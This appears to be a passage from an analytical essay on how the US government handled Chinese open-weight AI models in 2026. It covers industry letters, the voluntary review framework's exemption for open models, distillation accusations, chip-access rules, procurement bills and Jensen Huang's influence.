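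The signatories still had good reason to worry. Sriram Krishnan, a prominent opponent of restrictions, had left the White House. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo Kratsios sent to agencies in April about "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. On 8 July, *CNBC* relayed a report that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI (Cooper, 2026).

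### From the letters to the August framework

On 19 July, Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories had "laid their cards on the table" and that it was time for the rest of Silicon Valley to do the same. The start-ups' letter followed on 22 July and the larger companies' letter on 24 July. People close to the White House already wanted the signatories' support in a year-old argument, but there is no evidence that the signatories wrote at Sacks's request.

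The White House had also accepted one of the companies' main points, that legitimate distillation differs from copying, before they made it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that when Kratsios accused Moonshot on 22 July of copying Fable, he added that "legitimate AI distillation" plays "a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". Two days later, the industry letter asked officials to make much the same distinction. Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations that week, but only against Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

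On 23 July, American and British government testers reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. The finding weakened the security case for acting urgently against K3, whether or not it influenced the White House's discussions.

The best evidence that the campaign worked comes from a report by The New York Times in early August, which The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises. The newspaper spoke to more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry. Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had spent the preceding weeks debating tougher action, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration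 turned to making American models more competitive.

In addition to the letters, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta made their case in private messages, phone calls and video conferences. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week after the industry letter. The letters publicly showed officials how many companies objected, but in person Huang could answer the president's questions and offer him something in return.

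The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. OpenAI had signed the industry letter by then, which suggests that it saw no conflict between supporting open weights in general and opposing particular competitors. Amodei's denial that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models is consistent with the report, since a company can want tighter controls on Chinese developers without wanting to ban their models.

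On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework for the voluntary reviews, but it did not publish the text. According to Axios, the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Mitchell reports that officials told AI companies at a meeting the next day that they were considering adding open models later. Adding them would not contradict the framework's assurance, which covers only models that have already been released.

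*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July. These companies could request changes to particular sentences, while the other signatories of the letters had to guess what the framework contained. Two of the three had signed the industry letter, but the companies' edits are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone asked for the exemption.

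The exemption left open how Washington would treat Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. He expected officials to deal with those models through rules on access and government purchasing.

### Chips, government purchasing and disclosure

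On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported. But by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy. It stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract a model's reasoning, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It estimated that its measures cut how much reasoning people could extract by 90% to 99%. Zhou reports that Sacks thought such defences might reduce the need for government action. The defences may help explain why the government held back in the autumn, but they came too late to explain its August decision.

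The administration remained divided. In early October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a new White House task force on "super intelligence" that had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

#### The rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around American chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that officials were already preparing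 the rule in late August.

Neither July letter had focused on chip controls, but Amodei had asked for tighter ones in his reply. An American start-up can still download K3 and run it, but Moonshot will find it harder to train a successor. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the rule and American laboratories' efforts to stop distillation. If the controls work, the Chinese models that the start-ups can legally use will fall behind, and the start-ups may eventually lose much of what they wrote to protect.

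#### Bills on government purchasing

Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. It makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American start-up could still build a product on Qwen and sell it to private customers, but not to a federal agency.

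Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban the purchase and use of models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. The ban would also cover derivative models whose weights, parameters or training outputs come "substantially" from a restricted model. Ways to derive such a model include fine-tuning, distillation, merging, and quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

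The rule on derivative models is meant to stop contractors from renaming a Chinese model, but it could also affect American developers. If an American company trained its own model partly on Qwen's output, the Defense Department would have to decide whether that output made a substantial contribution, and might only be able to find out by asking the company. Zhou notes that the provision was still a proposal in October, and Congress was still considering the defence bill in early December.

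#### Disclosure and the House report

Reuters reported on 18 November that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Officials hoped to discourage companies from relying on the models without imposing restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would affect, said its AI ran "overwhelmingly" on American models and that American providers hosted the Chinese models it used.

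Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of these models. They agreed with the start-ups about the market, finding that cost, customisation and strong performance were driving adoption and that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance. Their first recommendation was to build one.

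But the chairmen drew a different conclusion about dependence. They compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, and that taxpayers later spent billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is limited because a downloaded model can be replaced without removing physical equipment. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University gave Gioino a better reason for concern. A company that builds its software around Chinese models expects them to keep improving, and Beijing could stop foreigners from getting the newest versions.

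### What the letters can explain

The table separates the measures that the signatories opposed from those that went ahead or remained under discussion.

| Measure | Did the letters oppose it? | Before 22 July | By early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking American use of Chinese open models | Yes | Officials had stopped several plans in 2025; pressure was rising again | Not adopted |
| Putting more Chinese AI developers on the Entity List | Yes, if it cut off access to their models | Committee approved DeepSeek in 2025; listing on hold | No listing over distillation as of October |
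| Reviewing open models before release | Only in general terms | Voluntary review planned, scope unsettled | Exempt, but officials may add them |
| Treating ordinary distillation as theft | Yes | Kratsios had defended ordinary distillation by 22 July | Government accusations focused on industrial-scale copying |
| Limiting Chinese developers' remote use of American chips | Not directly | Controls covered exports of advanced chips | Rule issued in November |
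| Keeping Chinese models out of government work | Not directly | Defense Department barred DeepSeek | Wider limits before Congress |
| Making companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Not directly | No known plan | Under discussion |

Most of the outcomes in the first four rows continued decisions that officials had made before the letters, so comparing requests with outcomes overstates the letters' success. In 2025, officials had rejected plans for similar restrictions when no comparable campaign was under way. The letters could therefore account for only the late July decision not to revive those plans, and perhaps for the exemption in the August framework.

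No official quoted in reports of these decisions cites either letter as a reason, though officials had little incentive to do so. The Times report is consistent with the letters having some effect, but its account of an "outcry" doesn't separate their influence from that of Huang's meetings or the executives' phone calls.

#### Relations with Beijing

Diplomacy is the best explanation for the stalled blacklist. Reuters reported this motive in June, before K3 existed, and industry officials told the Times they expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping visited in September. On 16 November Trump said relations with China were "very good" and suggested that, to avoid a "blow up", Lutnick might have delayed export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

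This motive explains only some of what Washington did. The Commerce Department still issued its chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. The motive also doesn't explain why the framework exempted American open models, since Beijing had little reason to care whether Washington reviewed them.

#### American open models

The administration's wish for American open models explains that exemption better. Trump's AI Action Plan had encouraged open weights a year earlier. In an interview quoted in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". He had also told reporters in July that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor.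 That remark is weaker evidence, because he was discussing a programme that scans software for flaws and may have meant open-source software rather than AI models.

The government did less to build American open models than its statements suggested. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out on 20 August that a White House list of 15 critical technologies left out open-weight AI. The progress Zhou describes came from companies that had signed the industry letter. Reflection AI, in which Nvidia had invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

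Wanting American open models doesn't explain why officials left Chinese models alone, because the same goal might have led them to restrict Chinese models to reduce competition for domestic developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Sacks had made that argument before either letter appeared.

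#### The limits of testing and enforcement

Tech Brew suggests officials may have exempted open models because anyone can remove their safeguards, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless". This explanation is only partly convincing, because the reviews measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, not how reliably it refuses, and government testers had just measured K3's abilities.

If an open model gets a bad result, its developer may have no good option except to delay the release, and officials can't require that under a voluntary framework. But no official has publicly given this as the reason for the exemption.

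A ban on Chinese models would have been even harder to apply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once anyone can download the weights. Large companies would probably have obeyed, so the difficulty of enforcement was a better argument against a general ban than against rules for cloud providers or contractors. Congress has since concentrated on contractors and government agencies.

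#### Huang's influence

The letters probably made it somewhat harder for officials to revive the restrictions in late July, especially since some of the advisers who had blocked them in 2025 were gone. But there is stronger evidence for Huang's personal influence than for the influence of the letter he promoted. Huang resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated him later that month after Trump and Vice President JD Vance personally intervened, convinced that he alone protected American-made open-weight models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026). The start-ups also wanted to keep Chinese models, but they had no comparable ally on that point.
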